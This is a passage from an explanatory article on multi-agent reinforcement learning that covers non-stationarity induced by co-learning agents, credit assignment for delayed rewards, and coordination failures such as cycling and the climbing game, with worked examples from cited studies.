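# Long-range planning and non-stationarity in multi-agent reinforcement learning: why learned policies may fail when other agents keep changing

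## What does it mean for other learners to make an environment non-stationary?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent can be a program playing one side of a game, a robot in a swarm, or the controller of one car among many on a road. Each agent has two problems. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the agent has to work out which of its past actions mattered. The effects of its actions also shift during training, because the other agents are learning too and change their behavior. This second problem is called non-stationarity.

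### One learner in a fixed world

The standard model of a lone learner is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, such as the position of every piece on a board. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a next state s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward r. A transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function gives the reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. The agent chooses actions using its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability that it picks a when it observes s.

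What the agent tries to make large is its return, the sum of rewards over an episode (one run from a starting state to an end). Usually later rewards count for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. The horizon is the number of steps over which actions can affect reward.

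Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent moves along a corridor of three cells and receives a reward of 1 for entering the right-hand cell, after which it can receive no more. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Let V be the value of the middle cell, meaning the expected return from there under the best policy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. The left-hand cell is one step further from the reward and has a value of about 0.857.

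An agent that does not know the transition and reward functions cannot write down that equation, and has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning does so by moving an estimate, after every step, towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In its best-known form, Q-learning, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for the return it expects from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The one-step update is

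Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′ and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. These estimates converge to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks α at a suitable rate. The proof also needs a stationary environment, as Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, stress: the transition probabilities and rewards must not change over time.

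Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the agent repeatedly takes a small step uphill on its expected return J:

θ ← θ + α∇J, with ∇J = E[ G ∇ log π(a | s) ].

*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula for stochastic policies, where G is the return that followed action a. Actions that tend to be followed by high returns become more probable, and the others become less probable.

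### Several learners in one game

A Markov game extends this model to many agents. The agents choose their actions simultaneously, and the next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and all the actions. For two agents choosing actions a and b, the transition function becomes T(s′ | s, a, b), and the expected rewards are r₁(s, a, b) and r₂(s, a, b). The rewards may be identical, directly opposed, or anything in between. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", as Stefano Albrecht points out in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, and both names are still in use. Littman argued for using it in reinforcement learning because a Markov decision process can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour.

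That restriction is also the key to what non-stationarity is. Suppose agent 2 really does keep to one policy, π₂(b | s). Agent 1 picks its action a without seeing b. For each b that agent 2 might choose, the probability of that choice is π₂(b | s), and the probability of then landing in s′ is T(s′ | s, a, b). Multiplying the two and adding up over every b gives the transition function that agent 1 actually experiences:

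T₁(s′ | s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b.

The same averaging gives its reward function:

R₁(s, a) = Σ π₂(b | s) · r₁(s, a, b), summed over b.

With more than two agents, b stands for the list of all the co-players' actions, and the product of their separate probabilities replaces π₂(b | s). Agent 2's policy now appears only as a set of weights inside T₁ and R₁, which together define an ordinary Markov decision process called the induced environment of agent 1. Garrido-Merchán states as an exact proposition that the optimal policy in the induced environment is a best response, meaning the policy that gets the most reward against those fixed co-players.

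Littman ran an experiment with a simplified two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. He trained four policies for a million steps each, then froze each one and trained a challenger against it with plain Q-learning. Because the frozen policy didn't change, each challenger was learning in a fixed environment, and a single-agent method was enough. Two of the frozen policies had been trained with Q-learning and had won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random, but they won none against their challengers. The other two had been trained with minimax-Q, a variant that aims for the best result against the worst possible opponent, and they won 35% and 37.5% of their games against their challengers. Littman attributes the Q-learning policies' losses largely to the fact that Q-learning looks for policies without any randomness, and in this game every such attack has a perfect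 defence.

When agent 2 learns, its policy changes with each update, and so do the weights in both sums. The functions T and r₁ stay the same because the board, rules and scoring have not changed. The game therefore stays fixed while the environment that each learner experiences keeps changing. Non-stationarity here means change over time in this induced environment. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) defines a new induced environment for every episode from the opponents' policies at that moment. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the objective game from each agent's "perspective environment" and points out that an agent's expected return can change even when the agent itself has changed nothing.

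Q-learning is no longer guaranteed to converge when other agents are also learning, because their learning changes the values that its estimates are supposed to approach. There is then no reason to expect the estimates to settle, even with unlimited data. Garrido-Merchán attributes this to a failure of the modelling assumption, which better engineering of the same algorithm would not fix.

### A partner that drifts

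The smallest useful example has one state and one step. Two agents each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. If the partner plays A with probability q, the induced reward is q for choosing A and 1 − q for choosing B, so the best response switches when q crosses one half. When the partner plays A 90% of the time, A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.1. If the partner drifts until it plays A only 40% of the time, A is worth 0.4 and B is worth 0.6. The best response changes from A to B even though the payoff rule stays the same.

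A Q-learner may not adapt to this change. Suppose it has learned the old values, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and always picks the action with the higher estimate. After the drift, its estimate for A falls towards 0.4, which is still above its outdated estimate of 0.1 for B. It therefore keeps choosing A and never updates its estimate for B, whose average reward is now 0.6. Trying B occasionally helps, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about nine tries of B, on average, to raise that estimate from 0.1 to above 0.4. If the learner tries B on one step in twenty, that takes some 180 steps, and the partner's policy may have changed again by then.

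The shrinking learning rate required for the convergence proof makes the problem worse. A common way to meet this requirement is to estimate an action's value as the average of all its rewards so far. After 1,000 plays of A with an average reward of 0.9, such a learner needs 4,000 more plays averaging 0.4 before its estimate for A falls to 0.5. In a fixed environment, this long memory helps because it averages out random variation in the rewards.

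For a policy gradient learner, the same flip appears as a change in the gradient's sign. If the learner plays A with probability p, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which has slope 2q − 1 in p. The slope is +0.8 with the original partner and −0.2 after the drift, so the same update rule that pushed the learner towards A now pushes it away from A, though more weakly.

In multi-agent training, the partner's policy drifts because the partner is also learning, from rewards that depend on what the first agent does. Each agent is part of the other's induced environment, and each one's learning changes the other's best response. In some games this makes their policies cycle. The changes can stop if the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to all the others. The matching game has three: both always play A, both always play B, or both toss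 a fair coin, which earns them only 0.5. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* recommends that researchers define the learning goal in terms of all agents' policies, as a Nash equilibrium does. "Each agent maximises its own return" is incomplete as a goal, because whether one agent's policy achieves it depends on the others' policies.

### Changes that look alike

A learner whose rewards stop matching its estimates cannot identify the cause from that mismatch alone. The cause may be the partner's learning or a change in the world itself. If the payoff for matching on A dropped from 1 to 0.3 while the partner behaved as before, the learner's estimate for A would fall in much the same way as it would if the partner had changed, but the game itself would be different. An agent with no co-players can also face changes in the world, which *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*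 (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) lists among the basic challenges of single-agent learning.

Incomplete observation can produce the same symptoms even when nothing is changing. For example, a partner might always repeat the learner's previous action. A learner with no memory, having played A for several rounds, tries B and earns 0, then tries B again and earns 1. The value of B seems to change, but the partner's rule is fixed, and a learner that remembered its own last action could predict the partner perfectly. Garrido-Merchán also covers this case. Fixed co-players with a finite memory still induce an ordinary Markov decision process, provided that the state includes the contents of their memory. If the learner cannot see those contents, its problem is partially observable, meaning that it must act on observations that do not reveal the whole state.

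More memory or better sensors can solve an observation problem, but they do not stop a partner's policy from changing, although they may help the learner track it. A partner that learns also differs from a machine part wearing out or the weather changing, because how the partner changes depends on how the learner acts toward it.

Whether an environment counts as non-stationary depends partly on how it is described. If the state included the co-players' parameters and learning rules, the entire training run would be one large stationary process, of which each agent sees a part. Some methods treat co-players' parameters as hidden state. This does not remove the difficulty, because modern neural networks can have millions of parameters, and Lin and colleagues regard inferring co-adapting policies from a limited history of play as exceptionally difficult.

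*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "non-stationary" in a different sense, for a game of fixed length whose rewards may depend on the step number. Such a game can be non-stationary even when no agent's policy changes, and adding the step number to the state removes this non-stationarity.

How fast the co-players change also matters. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish opponents that do not adapt, opponents that adapt slowly, and opponents that may switch abruptly to a different policy. Adapting slowly means that the policy can move only a small, bounded amount from one round to the next. A partner that slides from 90% to 40% over 500 rounds, a tenth of a percentage point at a time, adapts slowly, whereas making the same change in a single round would be an abrupt switch. The same rate of drift can also do more damage when the horizon is long, because each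 return then depends on more of the co-players' future behaviour.

The same survey sorts the standard responses into five categories, from least to most sophisticated. A learner can ignore the change and learn as if the environment were fixed. It can forget old experience and favour recent observations. It can respond to target opponents, whose class of behaviour the designer specifies in advance. It can learn a model of the co-players and revise it when they change. Finally, it can use theory of mind, modelling the co-players as agents that are also modelling it.

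## Why is it hard to learn from rewards that arrive many steps later, and what helps?

Long delays make learning hard even for an agent that is alone in a fixed environment. The agent has to work out which of its earlier actions earned a late reward, a problem called temporal credit assignment. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. They collect six informal descriptions of it that amount to much the same question, but find no agreed mathematical definition of credit.

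Long delays make learning hard for four reasons. The discount factor shrinks distant rewards, unrelated events add noise to the return, errors in value estimates build up from step to step, and the policy becomes more complicated to learn.

### Distant rewards are faint and noisy

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004%. The agent therefore values a reward of 0.0001 now more than a reward of 1 in a thousand steps. Raising γ to 0.999 increases the weight at 1,000 steps to about 37%. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) gives the time scale as 1/(1 − γ) steps and notes that behaviour adapts only to rewards within a small multiple of it. In a simulation that runs at 15 steps per second, the time scale for γ = 0.99 is less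 than seven seconds.

Discounting also gives more credit to actions that are closer in time to a reward, whether or not they contributed to it. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes this as a temporal prior. If an agent picks up a key, wanders for a minute and then opens a door, the last few steps of wandering get more credit for the reward behind the door than picking up the key does.

Setting γ at or near 1 and learning from the return of the whole episode makes distant rewards count, but the return then also includes rewards that the action didn't affect. Suppose one early action raises the return by 1, and each of the next 1,000 steps adds an unrelated random reward with a standard deviation of 1. The return then has a standard deviation of about 32. To measure the action's effect with a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs about 8,000 episodes with the action and 8,000 without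 it. With only 100 noisy steps, it needs about 800 of each.

Policy gradient methods usually subtract a predicted return from the actual one. This removes the predictable part of the variation caused by unrelated rewards but leaves the random part. Hung and colleagues show that when the unrelated rewards vary a lot, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards.

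They also demonstrated the effect in a task called Active Visual Match. An agent in a simulated maze has to find a coloured square, then spends 30 seconds collecting apples, and finally earns a reward if it picks the same colour from a line-up of four. Only the noise from the apple rewards differed between versions of the task. When the apples were worth nothing, an agent with an external memory and γ close to 1 learned to look for the square. When each apple was worth one point and the number of apples varied, the same kind of agent learned more slowly. At five points per apple, none of the standard agents learned to look for the square.

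### Value estimates inherit each other's errors

Temporal-difference learning avoids most of this noise because it uses the actual next reward and an estimate of all later rewards, which is called bootstrapping. The drawback is that each estimate depends on the one after it, all the way to the end of the episode.

Without discounting, small errors in value estimates can add up over many steps. If each estimate misses its training target by 0.01, always in the same direction, the estimate for a state 1,000 steps from the end is wrong by 10, even though each fit looks accurate. A discount factor of 0.99 would cap the total error at 1, but only by largely ignoring distant rewards. Learning is also slow, because a one-step update moves information about a reward back by only one step. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates temporal-difference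 learning needs to correct a wrong initial estimate can grow exponentially with the delay.

An n-step return shortens the chain. The learner adds up n actual rewards before it falls back on an estimate, so the target for Q(s₀, a₀) becomes

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a).

Q-learning with n-step returns is ordinary Q-learning when n = 1. With n = 64, a reward 4,096 steps away affects the first state's value through a chain of 64 value updates instead of 4,096.

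In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors accumulate in this way. Their combination-lock task has H states in a row and two actions. In each state, one action, chosen at random when the task is created, moves the agent forward, and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the last state, so it has to learn all H correct actions. The researchers trained deep Q-networks (DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table) on locks with 256 to 4,096 states, using either one-step or 64-step targets. They set γ to 1, so future rewards were not discounted. The datasets covered all the states evenly, and the correct values were the same for both methods.

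As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's performance fell faster than the other learner's. Park and colleagues found that the temporal-difference error, the gap between an estimate and its training target, was similar for both learners. They could also calculate the true values because the task is simple, and the one-step learner's estimates were much further from them, especially far from the end of the lock. A low temporal-difference error is therefore poor evidence that the value estimates are accurate.

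Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the target network (a lagged copy used to compute the targets) helped the one-step learner little or not at all. The researchers concede that they cannot rule out some combination of a huge network and a tiny learning rate that would work. They claim that one-step learning scales poorly with the horizon, and the experiment supports that well.

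### Policies for distant goals are more complicated

Even with accurate values, the policy still has to learn which action to take in each situation, which can be hard when the goal is far away. Suppose an agent is given a target location as an extra input. If the target is in the same room, the agent should move roughly towards it. If the target is at the far end of a maze, the right first move depends on the layout of the whole maze, and two targets on either side of a wall may require opposite first moves. Park and colleagues call this a second curse of horizon, separate from errors in value learning. They rely on earlier work and their larger tests for this claim, and did not run a small controlled experiment on it.

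A hierarchical policy splits the mapping from goals to actions into two parts. A high-level policy uses the final goal to select a subgoal, typically a state some n steps ahead. A low-level policy uses only that subgoal to select the next action. Each part is usually much simpler than a single policy that maps distant goals directly to actions.

### More data did not fix the problem

The larger tests used four simulated robotics tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for agents that must reach a specified state. One task involves picking up and placing eight cubes. In two others, a robot arm presses buttons to solve versions of the puzzle Lights Out, one with 20 buttons and one with 24. In the fourth, a humanoid robot must navigate a giant maze. The tests used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Scripted controllers generated datasets of 1 million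 to 1 billion transitions for each task, up to 1,000 times the usual size.

Park and colleagues made everything except the horizon easy. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might require generalising beyond the data. They compared four standard methods. Flow behavioural cloning imitates the actions in the data. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and SAC+BC are Q-learning methods that use temporal-difference learning, and SAC+BC penalises departures from the data. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL) estimates which actions tend to lead to which goals, without bootstrapping.

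None of the four methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the amount of data grew. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not come close to mastering them. The data does not seem to have been the cause, because the same methods generally improved with more data from the same scripts when there were only two cubes or 16 buttons.

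Shortening the horizon helped much more. Adding n-step returns to SAC+BC, without changing the network or the rest of the objective, raised performance substantially on many tasks. Making behavioural cloning hierarchical also helped, but on different tasks. On the eight-cube task, it was hard to get any success without subgoals.

The researchers' own method, SHARSA, combines both ideas. (The name stands for state, high-level action, reward, state, high-level action.) It has three parts:

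- An imitation policy proposes several subgoals, each resembling a state that trajectories in the data reached n steps later.
- A value function scores the proposals, and the agent picks the one with the highest score.
- A second imitation policy chooses the next action towards that subgoal.

The value function learns from n-step returns and estimates how well the behaviour in the data does from each subgoal. Training is simpler because it does not search for the best possible action at every update. A variant called double SHARSA also uses a value function to choose among low-level actions. SHARSA and double SHARSA were the only methods to achieve more than trivial success on all four tasks.

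However, neither reached 100% on all four tasks, and more data sometimes made the results worse. A two-level hierarchy shortens the chain of estimates but does not remove it. The horizon was probably not the only obstacle, since larger batches and longer training also improved SAC+BC in the humanoid maze, though not on the other three tasks. The study covers only fixed datasets, so it does not show how much the same remedies would help an agent that explores and collects new data as it learns.

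### What a shorter horizon can cost

An n-step return credits the first action with whatever happened over the next n steps, even though the later actions were chosen by whoever collected the data. A mistake at step five can therefore lower the estimated value of a good action at step one. For this reason, SHARSA assumes that the data is close to optimal over short stretches, and double SHARSA partly relaxes this assumption.

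*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) gives a small example in which a fixed three-step target stops the agent from finding the best route because it hides important decisions within those steps. A related problem arises with long sequences of actions. Scoring them can help a value function learn faster, but a policy that commits to one cannot react to what happens partway through. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) scores long sequences but lets the policy choose short ones. It outperformed every method it was compared with on OGBench's six hardest environments.

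Nidadala and Guthi (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that a learner restricted to short segments can fail even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 each time it takes a greedy action but receives a large penalty at the end if it ever took one. With 11 opportunities and a penalty of 100, always taking the greedy action yields 11 points within the learner's window but −89 overall, while never taking it yields 0. In another example, the agent's first choice determines the reward at the end of a long corridor, but the training segments leave out both the choice and the reward, so the two choices produce identical data.

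These proofs apply fully to learners that use no information from beyond the segment. Methods such as SHARSA are less affected because they end each segment with a value estimate, which can carry information from further ahead, but only if the state contains the relevant information. If nothing in the corridor indicates which choice the agent made, the estimate at the end of the segment cannot reflect that choice either. Nidadala and Guthi's condition for safety is that no two policies with different full returns look the same in every segment.

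Later methods try to shorten the chain further without fixing n. *Transitive RL* (2025) computes the value of a long segment from the values of two shorter ones that meet at a randomly chosen state. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) repeatedly cuts segments at their midpoints until it reaches single steps, then learns values from the bottom up. If reaching a goal d steps away is worth γ to the power d, the value of a segment is the product of the values of its halves. A segment of 4,096 steps needs 12 levels, whereas 64-step returns need 64 links. Information therefore passes through far fewer stages, but the values can still be inaccurate because each segment inherits errors from both of its halves.

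### Training on distant goals can make a policy ignore its goal

In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (October 2026) describe another way long horizons hurt policies. They studied hindsight relabelling, a common training method that takes an action from the data and treats a state the agent reached later as if it had been the goal all along. The designer can choose how much later that state is.

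The effect of that choice is hard to test because distant goals are also harder to reach. To control for this, the researchers used a perfect planner that gave every policy the same sequence of nearby subgoals during testing. The policies differed only in how far away their training goals had been. Policies trained by imitation were much worse at reaching these nearby subgoals if their training goals had been distant. The drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning, and its size depended on the training objective.

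A distant goal may reveal little about the next action. If a robot has to put three cubes in place, a state soon after its first movement shows which cube it picked up first, but the finished arrangement doesn't, because the robot could have placed the cubes in any of six orders. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the recorded behaviour depended only on the current state, the mutual information between the action and a later state (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other) never increases as that state moves further into the future. When the goal is nearly useless for predicting the action, a network can fit the data about as well using only the current state.

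Training on distant goals made the networks' actions less sensitive to the goal at every distance, including for nearby goals. The researchers measured this by slightly altering the goal and checking how much the policy's action changed. Distance itself does not seem to be the problem. Some policies kept performing well when their training mixed near and distant goals, whereas mixing in goals unrelated to the recorded actions made every method worse.

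Their remedy, Sobolev bootstrapping, first trains a teacher policy on nearby goals. A student policy for distant goals then learns to match both the teacher's actions and how those actions respond to small changes in the state. Adding this to an existing method raised success from 4% to 30% on a three-cube task and from 26% to 41% on a 16-button puzzle, but success with four cubes was only 3%. On a nine-button puzzle, the new method reached 15%, while a version of IQL reached 95%. The new method also needs considerably more computation, so for now it is more useful as evidence for the explanation than as a general solution.

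### Remembering an event is not the same as crediting it

A long delay can require memory as well as credit assignment. Hung and colleagues separated the two with a passive version of their matching task, in which the agent starts out facing the coloured square and so sees it without having to act. After 30 seconds of collecting apples, the agent has to remember the colour, but the action that earns the reward comes only moments before the reward. An agent with γ = 0.96, a time scale of under two seconds, solved this version. In the active version, the agent must also learn that searching for the square was worthwhile, which requires assigning credit across the 30 seconds.

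In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) define memory and credit assignment separately. A task's memory length is, roughly, how far back in its history an agent must look to predict the next reward and observation. Its credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to yield more reward than the alternatives.

They built two nearly identical mazes to measure each ability. Both have a long corridor with a junction at the end, and a cue that shows which way to turn there. In the passive maze, the agent sees the cue at the start. In the active maze, the cue is one step to the left, so the agent has to first step away from the junction to see it. That first step is rewarded only at the end. A small penalty for falling behind along the corridor ensures that agents learn to reach the junction in either maze, so a failure to explore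 cannot explain the results.

Agents built on transformers, the neural network design behind language models, solved the passive maze at lengths of up to 1,500 steps, while agents with an older recurrent design, the LSTM, began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both kinds failed at 250. The transformer agents had more than enough memory for that maze, which suggests that credit assignment was the bottleneck. Transformers helped at lengths of around 100, but adding layers did not make them succeed at the longest delays. The result shows that an agent can have the decisive event in memory and still not learn to bring it about. These were small networks trained from scratch, so the result does not establish a limit for much larger models.

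### Sending credit directly to the action

Three methods from 2018 and 2019 tried to connect a reward to the action responsible without passing through every step in between. Temporal value transport, which Hung and colleagues introduced, uses the agent's memory for this. To predict its final reward in the matching task, an agent learns to look up its memory of the coloured square. Whenever such a lookup is strong enough, the algorithm takes the value predicted at that moment and adds a large fraction of it to the reward at the time the memory was formed. If the lookup happens at time t₃ and the memory dates from t₁, the learning target at t₁ becomes

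r(t₁) + γV(t₁ + 1) + αV(t₃),

where V is the predicted value of a state and α sets how much of the later value travels back. The apples in between drop out of the extra term.

This agent was the only one in the comparison to solve the active task with five-point apples. It also solved a task in which it had to pick up a key long before it reached the locked door. In that task, its targets for the early steps varied almost 100 times less than the full returns. But the algorithm might credit an event that did not contribute to a reward, because the agent can look up a memory of that event simply to help predict the reward. On a set of ordinary tasks with no long delays, the agent mostly performed as well with the method as without it, and did slightly worse on one task.

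RUDDER moves rewards to the steps where the predicted return changes. After an episode, an LSTM processes the sequence of states and actions and predicts the final return at every step. Each change in the prediction becomes the reward for that step. If the predicted return rises from 0.1 to 0.8 when the agent picks up a key, the agent earns 0.7 immediately for picking it up. The changes add up to the final prediction, and a correction at the end makes the total equal to the actual return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same because every episode keeps its original total. They point out that temporal value transport lacks this guarantee.

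In the ideal case, the expected future reward under the new rewards is zero after every step, so the agent can compare actions by averaging their immediate rewards. The researchers tested RUDDER on a grid where an agent has to defuse a bomb. The agent loses a little reward for each step towards the bomb and gains a little for each step away. The large reward for defusing it comes only at the end, and only half the time. RUDDER learned much faster than the standard methods, and its lead grew rapidly as the delay increased.

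The results on Atari video games were less clear. RUDDER's final score was higher than its baseline's in 29 of 52 games and lower in 23. The gains were larger in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. They also acknowledge that the LSTM performs poorly on very long sequences and that its prediction errors can create spurious rewards. This is a serious limitation because the method needs a good predictor of the return to assign credit usefully.

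*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) estimates how likely it is that the agent took an action, given what happened later, rather than predicting what the action will lead to. It compares this probability, h(a | s, s′), where s′ is the later state, with π(a | s), the policy's ordinary probability of choosing the action. Suppose an agent picks up a key in 10% of all episodes, but had picked it up in every episode in which it opened the door. The ratio h/π for picking up the key is then 10 when the later state is the open door. If the agent had also picked up the key in 10% of the episodes in which it found an apple, the ratio for the apple is 1, which means that picking up the key did not affect its chance of finding the apple.

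Multiplying each later reward by this ratio, h/π, gives the correct value of the action. In the formula for how much better an action is than the policy's average, the factor becomes h/π − 1, which is zero for rewards that the action did not affect. A single episode can also improve the estimates for actions the agent did not take. The formula for later states still includes the discount factor, so the method removes noise from irrelevant rewards but does not give very distant rewards more weight.

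The agent has to learn the hindsight probabilities from the same limited experience, and errors in them become errors in credit. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning them efficiently as an open question, and *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) notes that they usually have to be estimated. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea differently, using information about the rest of the episode to separate an action's effect from outside luck. It gives conditions under which this reduces the variance of the policy update while keeping the update correct on average.

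Other methods have since built on RUDDER's idea of redistributing rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several that don't use the LSTM. One fits a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. Another spreads the return evenly over all the steps. A third fits the return using a random subset of steps, which takes less computation for long episodes but is less exact. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's condition for an ideal redistribution to segments of a language model's reasoning. In games with several learners, a method has to divide a shared reward among agents as well as steps.

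*Beyond Temporal Proximity*, from October 2026, replaces the return predictor with a graph of explanations. If the agent opened a door because it had a key, and had the key because it searched a drawer, the method moves part of the reward back along those links without changing the total. Its success depends on correct explanations, much as RUDDER's depends on accurate predictions. Eight years after RUDDER, the paper still describes the discounted return as the common way to handle delayed rewards.

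## What goes wrong when several agents learn at the same time?

Agents that learn together can fail even when every reward arrives immediately. Most of these failures show up in single-step games, which are small enough to work out by hand.

### Opponents that chase each other

Suppose one player chooses a number x and another chooses a number y. The first earns xy and the second earns −xy, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, has the same form. There, x and y measure how far each player's probability of showing heads is above one half, and the payoffs are four times as large.

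Each player learns by taking small steps up the slope of its own payoff. The slope of xy with respect to x is y, and the slope of −xy with respect to y is −x. With a step size of 0.1, the simultaneous updates are

x ← x + 0.1y and y ← y − 0.1x.

If the players start at x = 1 and y = 0, the first has no reason to move, but the second lowers y to −0.1. That gives the first player a reason to lower x, and the pair begins to circle the equilibrium. Squaring the two new values and adding them gives 1.01(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by the square root of 1.01. The distance grows by about half a percent per step and about 64% over 100 steps, during which the players circle the equilibrium just over one and a half times.

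With smaller steps, the players still spiral outward, but more slowly. At a step size of 0.01, a full loop takes about 630 steps and increases the distance by about 3%, compared with 37% at a step size of 0.1. If the players take turns, so that the second responds to the first's new number, the distance stays bounded but they keep circling. This happens because each player, though it follows its own slope correctly, calculates that slope as if the other player's number were fixed.

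Papoudakis and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate the same endless adaptation. If one player shows paper half the time and the other two signs a quarter of the time each, the opponent earns an average of 0.25 per round with scissors, 0 with paper and −0.25 with rock. The opponent therefore shifts towards scissors, the first player responds with more rock, and the opponent then moves to paper. At the equilibrium, both players choose each sign a third of the time, but their learning doesn't move them towards it. Because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, an outward spiral tends to end with players who heavily favour one sign and keep switching which one.

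Larger systems can cycle too. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, trained neural networks on a game in which two agents encode a message with a shared key while a third tries to read it. Rewards swung up and down as the agents adapted to one another, and standard independent learners often could not overcome these swings. Average reward is a poor way to detect a cycle. In the xy game, each player's payoff averages roughly zero over a loop, however wide the loop has become.

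### Partners that settle for a poor joint choice

Agents with identical rewards have no reason to try to outguess each other, but they can still settle on a joint action that isn't the best one available. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) introduced the climbing game to show how this happens. One agent picks a row of a payoff table, the other picks a column, and both receive the reward in that cell.

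| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint choice is row 1 with column 1, which gives a reward of 11. But at the start of training, both agents choose more or less at random. Against a uniformly random partner, row 1 gets −6.3 on average, row 2 gets −5.7 and row 3 gets 1.7. The column averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore move to their third action and get 5.

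They do not stay there. While the column agent keeps to column 3, the row agent discovers through occasional exploration that row 2 yields 6. After the row agent switches, the column agent finds that column 2 yields 7. The climb ends here, because an agent that moves alone from this point gets 6 at best and −30 at worst. Neither agent has a reason to be the first to return to its action 1. Row 1 would look best again only if the column agent played column 1 more than 61% of the time (splitting the rest evenly between the other two), and the column agent would need the row agent to play row 1 about 65% of the time.

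Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call the underlying problem relative overgeneralisation. Agents prefer the actions of a worse equilibrium because those actions do better when the partner chooses arbitrarily. The problem arises only when each agent has at least three actions, which they suggest is why it rarely appeared in the small test games common in multi-agent research.

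Seeing the partner's actions does not solve the problem. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with "joint action learners", which observe the partner's actions and keep a separate estimate for every combination of actions. The two kinds behaved much alike. A joint action learner can have an accurate estimate of the reward for row 1 with column 1, which is 11, but it still ranks its own actions by the reward it expects from each, given how often the partner has chosen each of its actions so far.

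### Optimistic learners

In a cooperative game, an agent's low reward may result from its partner's action. One response is to use an optimistic learner, which raises its estimate of an action's value when a reward exceeds that estimate and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the climbing game, its estimates for the three actions approach 11, 7 and 5, which ranks the actions correctly. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed this method in 2000 as distributed Q-learning.

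Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, proposed a milder version with two learning rates. If δ = r − Q(a) is the gap between the reward and the estimate, the update is

Q(a) ← Q(a) + αδ when δ ≥ 0, and Q(a) ← Q(a) + βδ when δ < 0, with β smaller than α.

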